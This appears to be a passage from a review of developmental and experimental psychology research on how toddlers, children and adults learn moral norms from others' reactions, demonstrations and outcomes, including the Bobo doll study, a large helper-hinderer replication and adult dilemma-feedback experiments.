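Dahl points out that whether a toddler could use differences this small depends on what it already knows. It would be hard to sort transgressions into kinds only by how mothers react, because the reactions overlap so much. But a toddler may already be able to tell force against a person apart from spilling by how the acts look and feel, and only need to learn which its mother takes more seriously.

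That second problem is much easier. If a mother gives direct commands about hitting 90% of the time, her child is about eight times as likely to hear ten direct commands in a row as it would be if she treated hitting like a mess and gave them 73% of the time. At the recorded rate, ten interventions over harm take about 15 hours, or a day and a half of a toddler's waking time. The calculation assumes that the commands are independent and that the child remembers them all, so it shows only that the evidence is available to the child.

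The children's own behaviour suggests that they noticed a difference. In cases of harm to others, they obeyed at once more often, even when the mother used no force, and they protested less than when she stopped them from making a mess. But they may have obeyed more readily because they had less to give up by stopping. In a third of the harm cases, the child had completed at least one harmful act before the mother stepped in, compared with 7% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the inconvenient ones.

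Dahl recorded only what mothers did. Judith Smetana, a developmental psychologist, had studied a wider set of reactions in the 1980s, first in day-care centres and then in homes. She compared moral transgressions, such as hitting or taking a toy, with breaches of convention, such as bad table manners. After a moral transgression, both the victim and adults usually responded, and their responses drew attention to the injury or loss. After a breach of convention, other toddlers mostly ignored it, while adults told the child to stop or reminded them of the rule. A victim's protest is therefore a useful clue to which kind of norm the child has broken.

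Toddlers may get little practice with this contrast, because conventions made up only about 2% of the cases in Dahl's recordings. Similarly, the rules that mothers reported to Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang (2000) when children were 14 and 24 months old mostly concerned safety, property and the treatment of other people, and conventions were added as the children got older. By about age three, children begin to judge moral norms and conventions differently in interviews.

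### Pointing out the victim's suffering

The psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that when a child hurts someone, how firmly adults object matters less than what they draw the child's attention to. He distinguished three kinds of response. *Power assertion* is the use of force, threats or punishment. *Love withdrawal* means turning cold or ignoring the child. In *induction*, the adult points out that the victim is hurt and that the child caused it.

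In Hoffman's account, induction connects the distress that children often feel when they see someone in pain to what they have just done, which makes them feel guilty. The next time they are about to hit someone, the memory brings back some of that guilt and gives them a reason to stop, whether or not anyone is watching. Threats make children think about what will happen to them, and love withdrawal makes them anxious about losing the parent's affection. Both would teach children to predict how others will react, whereas induction should teach them concern for the victim. Hoffman accepted that some pressure is necessary, because children who aren't listening learn nothing from an explanation, but too much leaves them too frightened or angry to take it in.

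Mothers in Dahl's recordings sometimes used induction. They gave some explanation in 41% of all cases, and were no more likely to do so when the child hurt someone than when the child made a mess. When they explained why the child shouldn't hurt someone, 63% of the explanations mentioned harm to others and 9% mentioned punishment. Together these figures suggest that mothers mentioned harm to the victim in about a quarter of harm cases. They could also hold the child's arm or speak sternly while explaining, so it is difficult to credit any later change in the child to the explanation alone.

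Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King (1979), in *Child Rearing and Children's Prosocial Initiations toward Victims of Distress*, provide some of the best-known evidence for Hoffman's view. They compared mothers' behaviour with how their young children responded when someone was upset. Children of more empathic mothers, including those who explained the victim's distress with evident emotion, did more to help and make amends, whether the children had caused the distress or only witnessed it. Children who caused the distress may make amends simply to avoid a scolding, so the bystander cases are more informative, although bystanders may still hope for praise. Because the mothers' explanations were themselves emotional, the result doesn't show that calm reasoning works better than emotion.

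In *Caregivers' everyday moral reasoning predicts young children's aggressive, prosocial, and moral development*, Essler and Paulus (2022) asked 220 mothers in Germany with children aged 5 to 46 months to report each evening for nine days on the worst thing their child had done to someone. The mothers described 884 transgressions, mostly physical. Five months later, mothers who had reasoned more reported less aggression and more sharing and comforting. Each extra point on the five-point reasoning scale was associated with about 0.4 points more on the four-point comforting scale. Reasoning did not significantly predict helping or defiance.

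These results support induction less strongly than they first appear to. The reasoning scale included both questions about how the victim felt and "You are not allowed to do that!", while "That hurts!" was grouped with "No!" in a separate scale of directive remarks. The directive scale also predicted more sharing. Only about 60 of the children had follow-up data, and Essler and Paulus did not control for age when they predicted later behaviour. Mothers reasoned more with older children, and older children are generally better at comforting people, so age could explain part of the association.

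Their analysis of single incidents did take age into account. When a mother reasoned with her child, the odds that the child then made amends, offered an excuse or judged its own behaviour negatively were about 2.7 times as high. Children were more likely to cry after physical intervention, a reprimand or the removal of an object. Hoffman would expect this pattern, but the same mother described both her own reaction and her child's, hours after the event. Coders also counted some commands and directions as reasoning.

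### Temperament, guilt and conscience

Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist who followed groups of children from toddlerhood onwards, studied *conscience*, which she defined as guilt after wrongdoing and keeping to rules without supervision. To measure guilt, researchers led a child to believe they had damaged something valuable and watched their reaction. To measure rule-following, researchers told the child not to touch some attractive toys, then left the child alone with the toys. A child who holds back only because they expect a scolding should be more tempted once the adult has gone, though they may still expect the adult to find out. Playing with the toys also hurts nobody, so the task provides little evidence about concern for victims.

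Kochanska found that, among fearful toddlers, gentle discipline with little use of power predicted a stronger conscience later. It made little difference among fearless ones, for whom a warm, cooperative relationship with the mother was the better predictor. She argues that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child uneasy enough to pay attention, whereas a fearless child barely notices it and is more likely to adopt a parent's rules out of a wish to cooperate. In a reward model, the two children would assign different values of r to the same scolding. The fearless child's way of learning is closer to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' external alignment, in which learners move towards the values of people they care about.

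Children may learn how to behave from watching their mother as well as from hearing her objections. In one of these longitudinal studies, mothers showed their children actions to copy when the children were 14 and 22 months old. Children who copied more willingly showed more guilt and followed rules better at 33 and 45 months. They may have learned to behave well by imitation, or eager copying may be an early sign of a child who likes to go along with their mother.

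Kochanska and others often treat a parent's use of power as a fairly stable trait, while Dahl emphasises the type of transgression. The recordings support both views. According to Dahl, a separate analysis of his data found that some mothers were more forceful than others overall, but that both forceful and gentle mothers became more forceful when the child had hurt someone.

### Parents respond to the child they have

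All of these studies observe parents and children who have been influencing each other since birth. A mother's explanations may lead her child to comfort others, but she may also explain more because her child listens. Dahl's recordings show how quickly children can affect what parents do. Mothers gave explanations in 67% of cases when the child protested and 40% when it didn't. Smetana and colleagues found that a child's temperament, as rated by its parents, helped predict which rules its mother considered important.

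Differences between children also appear early. In the longitudinal study *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, people who knew the same toddler tended to agree about how angry and aggressive the child was, and these differences were stable. A mother who reasons with an easygoing two-year-old may have an easygoing three-year-old whatever she says. Following children over time therefore helps only if researchers account for how each child behaved at the start, and Essler and Paulus did not do this.

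Shared genes are another possible explanation. An empathic mother may talk more about victims' feelings and also pass on genes that make her child more responsive to distress. Researchers can remove this genetic link by studying adoptive families, although an adopted child still affects how its parents behave. They can also compare identical twins whom a parent treats differently. Dahl studied only one child per family, as did Essler and Paulus, so neither study could make that comparison. Randomly assigning some parents to training in victim-centred explanations would address both shared genes and the child's effect on its parents, provided the training changed how parents responded at home.

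The families are also a narrow group. In Dahl's sample, 77% of the caregivers had a college degree, and all the families had volunteered for research. Even within the United States, other researchers found that some low-income mothers encouraged toddlers to hit back, though not to hit first. In the Inuit families that the anthropologist Jean Briggs observed, adults rarely corrected very young children at all. Scheduled lunchtime visits will also miss most of the aggressive conflicts that happen when mothers are under stress, for example while rushing to drop the child off at day care before work. Many mothers told Dahl in earlier interviews that conflicts often broke out at such times.

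## Experiments with infants and children

It is hard to tell from family observations what a child learned from any one reaction, because parents and children influence each other. An experimenter can randomly assign what each child sees and then compare children who saw different things. However, these experiments are limited to harmless acts, and they usually test children only minutes later.

### Copying an attack on a doll

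In the most famous of these experiments, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 72 children aged between three and almost six at Stanford University's nursery school. A third of the children made pictures in one corner of a room while an adult in the opposite corner attacked a large inflatable "Bobo doll". Children often punch such dolls anyway, so the adult also did things they would be unlikely to think of, such as sitting on the doll to punch its nose or hitting its head with a mallet, and added remarks like "Sock him in the nose". Another third saw an adult quietly assemble a construction toy and ignore the doll. The rest saw no adult. The researchers matched the groups on how aggressive the children usually were at nursery.

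An experimenter then took each child to a room outside the main nursery building and let them start playing with some attractive toys. After about two minutes she took the toys away, so that every child was somewhat frustrated. Each child then spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller doll, a mallet and various other toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what the child did.

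Of the 24 children who had seen the attack, 22 copied some of the adult's unusual acts. Children who had not seen it rarely performed these acts. The 24 had not been able to practise while watching, and nobody had rewarded them or the adult.

The attack had a clearer effect on the form of the children's aggression than on its amount. The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they punched the doll in ordinary ways or played aggressively with toy guns. Children who had seen the attack hit other objects with the mallet 20.0 times on average, compared with 13.3 for those who had seen no adult, but this difference could be due to chance. The quiet adult made a larger difference to the girls, who hit objects with the mallet 0.5 times on average after watching one, compared with 13.1 for girls who had seen no adult. These girls may have learned restraint, but the quiet adults seem to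 have subdued the children generally, since the children who watched them also spent more time sitting without playing.

The children already had views about who may fight. One said of the female attacker, "That's not the way for a lady to behave", while another called the man "a good fighter like Daddy". Boys copied more physical aggression than girls did, especially after watching the man. Children who start with different norms can therefore learn different things from the same demonstration.

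Nothing in the scene suggested that the attack was wrong. The doll could not be hurt, an adult attacked it openly, and during the test the experimenter sat in the corner doing paperwork and did not object. Bandura and colleagues themselves suggest that children who watch an aggressive adult may infer that aggression is permitted. A child who copied the attack may have concluded, correctly, that people are allowed to hit this doll, so the experiment does not show that the child would hit a playmate.

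### Learning an act and performing it

In 1965 Bandura showed children a film in which an adult attacked the doll and was then rewarded, punished, or neither. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, children who saw the adult punished copied the attack far less than the others. When the experimenter then offered snacks and stickers for each act the children could reproduce, almost all of them could do what the adult had done, whichever ending they had seen.

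*Albert Bandura*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, distinguishes learning a behaviour from performing it. Children who saw the behaviour punished were less willing to show what they knew, but they had learned the acts as well as the other children. A child who watches an older brother hit someone and get scolded may likewise learn both how to hit and that hitting leads to a scolding, and may hit someone later when a scolding is no longer likely.

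These children changed their behaviour as soon as they heard about the stickers, as a model-based learner would, whereas a model-free learner would have needed new experience first. They also learned from the offer that this adult wanted to see the attack, so they may have responded to the permission as much as to the reward.

### Anger at somebody else

Bandura's children were at least three years old. *Emotional Eavesdropping* (Repacholi and Meltzoff, 2007) tested whether 18-month-olds learn from reactions to other people. An experimenter showed each infant how to do something with a new object, such as pulling apart a plastic dumbbell that made a popping sound. After two demonstrations, a second woman came in and watched the third. She responded to the experimenter either in a matter-of-fact tone or with anger ("That's aggravating! That's so annoying!"). The researchers chose words that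 infants would not usually understand, so the infants had to rely on her face and tone.

The woman then fell silent and looked neutral, and the infant had 20 seconds with the object. The first experiment, with 96 infants, varied whether the angry woman stayed or left. In the second, with 72 infants, she always stayed, but after an outburst she either faced the infant or turned her back and read a magazine. Each infant went through this with three objects.

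| The second woman's behaviour | Acts copied, out of 3 | Average delay before touching the object |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: neutral, stayed in view | 2.28 | 0.7 seconds |
| Experiment 1: angry, stayed in view | 1.69 | 4.9 seconds |
| Experiment 1: angry, left the room | 2.78 | 0.4 seconds |
| Experiment 2: neutral, faced the infant | 2.33 | 0.8 seconds |
| Experiment 2: angry, faced the infant | 1.67 | 3.0 seconds |
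| Experiment 2: angry, turned her back | 2.71 | 0.6 seconds |

The infants held back only when the woman who had been angry could see them. They seem to have been predicting her reaction. If they had acquired a habit of avoiding the act, or a belief that it was wrong, they should also have held back when she could not see them.

A simpler explanation is that the infants may have forgotten the woman's anger when she turned away, because they could no longer see her face. Repacholi and Meltzoff think forgetting is unlikely, because in an earlier study 14-month-olds still remembered after an hour which of two objects someone had reacted to emotionally. They also doubt that the infants were just frightened, since infants who saw the anger looked no more upset than those who saw the neutral exchange.

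The infants were slow even to touch the object, so they may have thought the woman was angry because it was off limits, not because it had been pulled apart. Either way, they changed their behaviour in response to someone's disapproval of an act that hurt nobody.

Repacholi and Meltzoff give the everyday example of an infant who sees its mother scold an older sibling for throwing a ball at a window. All the infants in Dahl's recordings had an older sibling, so they could have learned from many scoldings besides the ones they received.

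### A norm from a single action

Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm when nobody reacts to the action. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that children can think there is a right way to do an action even if an adult neither teaches it nor says "this is how it goes". The adult in those sessions could still act as though the action was familiar. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, also removed that hint.

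In the second of their two experiments, a woman rummaged in a bag of rubbish, laughed at what she found, and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell across the table with a piece of wood. The child then had a turn. Finally a puppet, which had been "asleep" during the demonstration, moved the shell with the same piece of wood but held it differently. The researchers recorded whether the child objected, told the puppet what to do, showed it the original way or told on it to the adult.

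Each of the 48 children had four opportunities to protest. They protested 0.94 times on average if the woman had demonstrated the action to them, and 0.81 times if they had noticed a stranger doing it at the next table. If the stranger had moved the object by accident, saying "Oops!", the average was 0.19. Children protested more in the first experiment, where the woman took the objects from her own bag and some were clearly made as tools, but the pattern was the same, with averages of 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38.

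The children cared whether the adult meant to do it and were not just defending whatever they had seen first, since the movement and the result were the same in the accidental condition. But even after a stranger had acted deliberately, they did not object to about 80% of the puppet's deviations in the rubbish experiment. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to intervene, although the study had already excluded the few who never corrected or helped the puppet during a warm-up.

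"Protest" also covered a wide range of behaviour. A child who says "You should not do it this way!" is applying a norm, but one who says "Push it with this one!" may only be recommending the adult's method, assuming that adults usually know what they are doing.

A single action is weak evidence for a rule, because the woman may just have felt like pushing a snail shell. In Bayesian terms, a child who infers a norm from it must already have expected deliberate but apparently pointless acts to follow norms. This expectation is sensible for a newcomer, because adults do things like clink glasses before drinking and bow to each other, and a child who assumes there is a proper way to do them will usually be right. The same expectation will occasionally lead the child to enforce a norm that nobody else holds.

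Children as young as 18 months correct others when an adult has made the norm clear. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, taught toddlers a simple game. When a puppet played it differently, the toddlers intervened more if the adult had presented the action as how "we" do it than if she had presented it as her own preference.

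By three, children also take the context into account. Paulus and Schmidt report in *The early development of the normative mind* that children apply the rules of a game only where it is being played. According to Butler et al. (2015), whether children enforce a norm also depends on the kind of norm and who breaks it. In the 2012 experiment they cite, three-year-olds objected to harm no matter who caused it, but objected to breaches of convention mainly when a member of their own group was responsible. The children seem to assume that a rule against harm applies to more people than the rules of a game do.

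### Copying steps that do nothing

*Over-imitation* means copying parts of a demonstrated action that do nothing towards its goal. Researchers first noticed it when three- and four-year-olds watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied steps that they could see had no effect on the reward. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes that people in several cultures do this, adults included, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out the useless steps and go straight for the reward. (Researchers have since looked for the same tendency in language models.)

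Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) give three competing explanations for why children copy the useless step. Children may wrongly believe that it is necessary, they may want to feel close to the adult, or they may understand that it has no effect but consider it part of how the activity is done. Over-imitation is a form of norm learning only under the third explanation.

In 2012, the developmental psychologist Ben Kenward had 48 children aged three and five watch, together with a puppet, a demonstration that included a useless step. When the puppet left out that step, most of the children protested, even after it had reached the goal. By then they could see that the step was unnecessary, so a mistaken belief about cause and effect can't easily explain the protest. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) had an adult present the same sequence either as a way of getting a result or as an activity with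 its own method. Children copied the useless step more, and criticised the puppet more for omitting it, when the adult had emphasised the method.

*Social Learning in the Real-World*, by contrast, reports that children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment copied useless steps at high rates without interacting with the person who demonstrated them. The paper argues that social explanations have trouble accounting for this, and that people may copy everything first and later drop the steps that turn out not to matter. The two sets of findings are compatible if copying has more than one cause. Someone alone with an unfamiliar device has good reason to copy every step, but a child who scolds a puppet for skipping a step, even though the puppet succeeded, must have some other reason.

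Keupp and others reported in 2016 that preschoolers were less inclined to copy a useless step if it had a material cost. This would fit with children treating the step as a convention worth following only when they lose little by it, but a child who was merely unsure whether the step mattered might make the same choice. Some children have kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage.

In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children learning to solve a puzzle box copied antisocial and prosocial models equally until they learned that there was another solution. They then preferred the prosocial model's method. If this extends beyond puzzle boxes, a child who has only seen arguments settled by bullying may copy the bully without admiring him. Showing the child another way to settle arguments could then help more than criticising the bully.

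### When a teacher allows hitting

Interviews in a tradition started by the psychologist Elliot Turiel suggest that children do not learn morality by treating every deliberate act they see as binding, or by simply accepting what authorities tell them. A child who learned in the first way would come away from a rough playground believing that they ought to hit people. The interviewers ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it, which is the usual test for a moral norm. Children generally accept that a school can change its dress code, but say that hitting would still be wrong at a school where the teachers permit it, because it hurts.

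These answers are evidence against the view that children consider an act wrong only because adults forbid it. They are compatible with learning from reactions, because the victim cries whether or not the teacher has allowed the blow. Turiel and his colleagues think that children work out that hitting is wrong largely from experiences like this. The victims' protests that Smetana observed would provide such experiences.

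Children may also remember how often their parents have told them not to hit, and doubt that one imaginary teacher can overrule them. They may have heard the explanation "it hurts" at home too. In 1985, Smetana therefore asked preschoolers about acts with made-up names, so that they had to rely on what she told them about each act instead of on memory. If an act made another child cry, the children judged it much as they would judge hitting, and if it only broke a rule, they judged it more like a breach of convention. This suggests that they could use a victim's distress to classify an act they had never heard of.

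A child can judge that an act is wrong without feeling bad about it. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian reported in 1988 that most four-year-olds expected a child who stole sweets to feel happy because he had got what he wanted, while most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad. The younger children knew that stealing was wrong but gave little sign of expecting the thief to feel guilt or concern for the victim.

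### Helpers and hinderers

Some researchers have looked for moral evaluation in infants too young to have received much correction. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden figure with eyes that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When offered the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the object on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself, which suggested that they were not just attracted to upward pushes.

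Some psychologists and philosophers took the result as support for innate moral principles, while others proposed simpler explanations. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced happily at the top after the helper pushed it up, and reported that infants chose whichever character they had seen when the climber bounced. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian covered a wider range of scenes and estimated that about two in three infants prefer the kinder character. It also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

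*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger test of the hill scene. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents followed the same preregistered procedure. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was preferred by 49.3%. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from 50% or from each other.

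If about half of the 567 infants saw the version with a climber, the margin of error on the 49.3% is about six percentage points either way. That is easily precise enough to rule out a preference in two out of three infants in this test, let alone in 26 out of 28, as in the original experiment.

Infants may still prefer helpers. The laboratories used a standardised video, which infants may find harder to follow than a live show. They also excluded 44% of the infants they tested, although this would hide a real preference only if the excluded infants were unusually likely to have one. Other scenes, such as one character giving a ball back and another running off with it, need their own large replications. But the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that infants judge helping and hindering without having learned to.

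Even if infants reliably prefer helpers to hinderers, they would have much to learn about morality. An infant may reach for a helper because it expects to benefit from one, without disapproving of the hinderer. This preference could still affect later learning if infants pay closer attention to characters they like or copy them more readily.

### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments measured what children did immediately after seeing something. ShortCutsTV's *Bandura, Ross & Ross (1961) then and now* (2011) notes that the doll experiment did not examine whether the children stayed more aggressive. It also describes later research in which violent videos made people serve more hot sauce to someone who disliked spicy food, an effect that soon wore off.

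Memory of an act can last much longer. In an earlier experiment that Repacholi and Meltzoff describe, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light panel by touching it with his forehead. A week later, 66% of them did the same, compared with none of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration. Bandura's distinction applies here too, since a child may remember how to attack a doll long after it stops wanting to.

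To find out whether a single demonstration has a lasting moral effect, researchers would have to test the children again after weeks or months, with the original adult absent, when breaking the norm would bring a benefit and hurt somebody. Kochanska's tests with forbidden toys come closer to such a test than the doll experiment, but she could not randomly assign children to their mothers.

Researchers can also learn little from a single session about the effects of repetition. The infants in Repacholi and Meltzoff's experiment saw a stranger get angry three times, whereas toddlers at home meet objections throughout the day. With daily exposure, effects that fade within minutes could add up, or the child could get used to the anger and stop responding to it. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by randomly assigning children to one demonstration or to many spread over several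 months, and then observing how they treat their playmates.

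## Experiments with adults

Unlike young children, adults in an experiment can read a dozen moral dilemmas in one sitting, rate how wrong an act is on a scale from 0 to 100, and decide whether to punish a stranger. They also have decades of moral experience, so if their choices or judgements shift within half an hour, moral learning doesn't end with childhood.

In some of these experiments, adults see the results of their own decisions. In others, they see what other people do, or how an onlooker feels about an act. Researchers also measure different things afterwards. The choice of measure matters because someone can learn to predict that others will be angry without thinking the act any worse, or can go along with a group's choices without changing their mind.

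### When breaking a rule works out well

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested 2,328 adults in four experiments. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, adapted from historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. The researchers use "cost-benefit reasoning" to mean a fairly naive calculation of how many people an option is likely to help or harm. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man, frozen by fear or cold, is blocking a rope ladder. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people behind him escape.

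After each choice, participants read what happened. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of two conditions. In the first, cost-benefit reasoning always led to the better outcome. Pushing the man saved all the other passengers, and leaving him there meant that everyone drowned. In the second, following the rule always led to the better outcome. If the participant left the man alone, the man stumbled and fell off, and the others escaped. If the participant pushed him, the man pulled the ladder down with him and everyone drowned. Nobody praised or blamed the participants, so they could learn only from the consequences.

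In the first experiment, with 387 people, about half of each group chose the cost-benefit option in the first dilemma. By the last dilemma, 68% chose it in the group where cost-benefit reasoning had worked, and 44% in the group where following rules had worked. Participants' ratings of how right each option was changed less consistently than their choices. Some people may therefore have become more willing to push the man without becoming much more convinced that it was right.

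Participants could have learned something general ("working out the numbers goes well") or something about the act itself ("stepping in goes well"). Maier and colleagues call the first kind metacognitive learning, because people learn about their own ways of deciding. To tell the two apart, they varied which option required action. Cost-benefit reasoning favoured acting in eight dilemmas, including the ferry one, and the moral rule favoured acting in the other five. In one of those five, a vet who develops vaccines through animal experiments has to decide whether to resign. The rule against killing animals favours resigning, while cost-benefit reasoning favours staying, because the vaccines could save many more animals.

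The model that fitted best when cost-benefit reasoning worked assumes that people estimate how often each way of deciding leads to a good outcome. Suppose a participant starts as if each way had produced two good and two bad outcomes. She then uses cost-benefit reasoning three times, with good results, and follows a rule twice, with bad results. Her estimates become 5/7, or 71%, for cost-benefit reasoning and 2/6, or 33%, for rules. If she chooses between them using the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with β = 3, she will use cost-benefit reasoning about 76% of the time in the next dilemma.

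In the second experiment, models of this general kind of learning best fit 89% of participants when cost-benefit reasoning worked, but only 28% when rules worked. Most of the others in the rule condition seemed to learn whether to act or hold back. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there is only one kind of cost-benefit reasoning but many rules. The problem of scope arises again here, since someone who finds that refusing to kill turned out well has learned little about whether to commit fraud.

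### What carried over to other decisions

After the dilemmas, participants answered general questions about morality. One scale measured whether they accept harming some people for the greater good, and another measured their commitment to moral rules. In the last three experiments they also divided £200 between charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional medical research. The table gives the differences between the two conditions in standard deviations (d), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

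| Experiment | Participants | Acceptance of harm for the greater good | Commitment to moral rules | Donations to the cost-benefit option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 higher where cost-benefit reasoning worked | Not measured | Not measured |
| 2 | 380 | 0.42 higher | 0.17 lower | 0.17 higher (£97.70 against £86.73) |
| 3 | 834 | 0.52 higher | 0.20 lower | No reliable difference across three pairs of charities |

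The effects were clearest on the questions that most resembled the dilemmas. The effect on donations was small. In the larger third experiment, it did not reappear reliably for the average participant, although it did appear among people whose earlier choices showed strong signs of metacognitive learning.

In these experiments, participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. So in the fourth experiment, 727 people took part in what looked like two unrelated studies, the first from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second from University College London. The second began two hours after the first on average, although almost a quarter of participants started it within ten minutes. The differences in moral views and donations still appeared among participants who showed strong signs of metacognitive learning. The researchers had planned to test only this group,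 so the result doesn't show how much an average participant had changed.

Nobody yet knows whether the change lasts until the following week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same acts in similar dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Maier and colleagues could retest their participants at similar intervals. They would need to retest both conditions, because people's answers can also change for other reasons.

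### What the participants had learned

Maier and colleagues also looked for model-free learning, in which a bad outcome lowers the value of the act itself. In the second experiment, they asked participants to imagine being an actor who points a fake gun at another actor's face and pulls the trigger. Nobody can get hurt, so any unease must come from the act itself. If participants had learned in a model-free way, those who had seen rule-breaking go badly should have felt worse about pulling the trigger. The difference was tiny and could easily be due to chance (d = 0.06).

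By contrast, the two groups differed in what they expected to happen in new dilemmas. Each thought the kind of option that had worked before was more likely to work again, which fits model-based learning. But the null result with the gun is weak evidence against model-free learning, because thirteen short stories, only some of them about killing, would have had to change an aversion to shooting people that most participants had probably had all their lives.

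Of the four things a learner may acquire, participants here acquired something closest to a forecast, though of outcomes rather than reactions. They judged for themselves how good each outcome was, and could keep the same standard throughout. Someone who finds that white lies usually backfire may become more honest without caring more about honesty or her friends.

At most about 5% of participants showed no learning from outcomes, and Maier and colleagues infer that very few people follow rules whatever the consequences. That inference probably goes too far, because a person who would never push a real man off a ladder might push an imaginary one after reading several times that such acts turned out well. The stories also made outcomes unusually clear. Each choice had an immediate result, printed in green if it was good and red if it was bad, whereas people who break a promise in real life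 may never find out what would have happened if they had kept it.

### Being told "correct" without a reason

Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, gave adults feedback that contained no consequences. In their first experiment, 130 people imagined that kidnappers were holding two groups of hostages and would let them save one group. A picture of a die represented each group, with small silhouettes of people inside its dots. Both dice always showed the same total number of people, but one had more dots with fewer people in each.

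Some participants saw "correct" when they saved the group with fewer dots, and others when they saved the group with more. A control group got no feedback. Over 30 rounds, participants in both feedback conditions learned their rule, scoring more than three standard deviations above chance. They kept using it in the next 20 rounds, which had no feedback. The control group mildly preferred the die with more dots, so people may not start out completely neutral even about an invented rule.

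The feedback did not fully identify the rule. When the totals are equal, the die with fewer dots also has more people per dot. A participant could believe that she should save the smaller number of dots or the most crowded dot, and she would be told "correct" either way. Partington and colleagues' learners faced the same difficulty with rules about hats and Hibbles. In their rule-learning experiments, Nichols and others ask what people think a rule covers, but Kusev and colleagues measured only whether people's choices matched the rule.

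These participants therefore probably did not acquire a moral norm. They may have thought that hostages on a die with more dots had a stronger claim to rescue, but more likely they had worked out how the researchers were scoring their choices. Participants followed an arbitrary rule when it didn't reduce the number of people saved, but they didn't let it override a reason they already accepted. In a second experiment, when the learned rule conflicted with saving more people, they preferred to save more people. A "like" on a social media post is similar feedback in one respect, since the person who posted is rewarded without being told why.

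### Treating common behaviour as right

Other people's conduct can also change an adult's judgement. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments in which they varied how many people behaved selfishly or generously. Participants watched others play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much of it to invest for the whole group's benefit. After every round, participants judged whether the players' choices were right and whether the players deserved a penalty.

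Participants always thought better of generosity than of selfishness, but they judged either behaviour to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. Karolinska Institutet, where several of the researchers worked, reports in *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) that how common a behaviour was also affected participants' willingness to pay to punish selfish players. It therefore influenced their actions as well as their judgements, at least during the game. Participants also judged common behaviour faster than rare behaviour.

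The risk of being exploited could justify judging selfishness less harshly when it is common, but it can't explain why participants thought less of generosity when it was rare. A player who keeps the money while everyone else invests takes advantage of them, whereas one who keeps it when nobody else invests may just be avoiding exploitation, which is arguably less bad. Investing when nobody else does, however, costs the player more and seems, if anything, more admirable.

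How common a behaviour is may instead be evidence of the injunctive norm. If most members of a group do something, they probably don't strongly disapprove of it. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people make this inference and also its reverse, inferring that approved behaviour is common. People also confused the two kinds of norm when recalling them, and information about how frequent a behaviour was changed their own moral judgements. A learner who reasons this way will often be right, but will be wrong in the playground where hitting is common and adults disapprove of it.

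It also seems to matter whose behaviour is common. Participants in Goldring and Heiphetz's *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms* expected a fictional character to think an act more moral if it was common in the character's own group. How common it was in another group made no difference. The participants were predicting someone else's judgement, and their own might have been less partial.

Outside the laboratory, the link between how common a behaviour seems and how moral people judge it to be is harder to interpret. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* used answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. Respondents tended to find a behaviour easier to justify if they thought it was common. But people who cheat on their taxes have a reason to believe that everyone does it, so their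 moral views could be shaping their estimates of how common cheating is.

Lindström and colleagues used computer simulations to explore what happens if everyone judges behaviour by how common it is. The simulated norms were stable for long periods and then changed suddenly. This makes sense, because each person who follows a norm makes others more likely to approve of it. A few dissenters barely change how common a behaviour is, but once enough people switch, others start to approve of the new behaviour because it is common.

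### Joining others in punishing

In *Crowdsourcing punishment*, Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2019) found that people's decisions to punish depend heavily on what others have chosen, so someone who sees several onlookers punish an offender may be wrong to conclude that they all disapprove independently. In five experiments, 399 participants responded to another player who had divided money unfairly, for example by keeping $9 out of $10 and giving the participant $1. The participant could accept the split, raise their own share to $9 while the other player also kept $9, or swap the two shares so that the other player got only $1. The last two options pay the participant the same, so anyone who swaps the shares is choosing to make the other player worse off.

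Participants first made these decisions alone. They then joined four other people, and the majority's choice decided the outcome. The researchers had fixed how many of the four would punish. In the first experiment, participants saw the others' choices before making their own. The group could raise a participant's predicted rate of punishment by up to 30 percentage points, after allowing for how unfair the split was and how often the participant had punished when alone.

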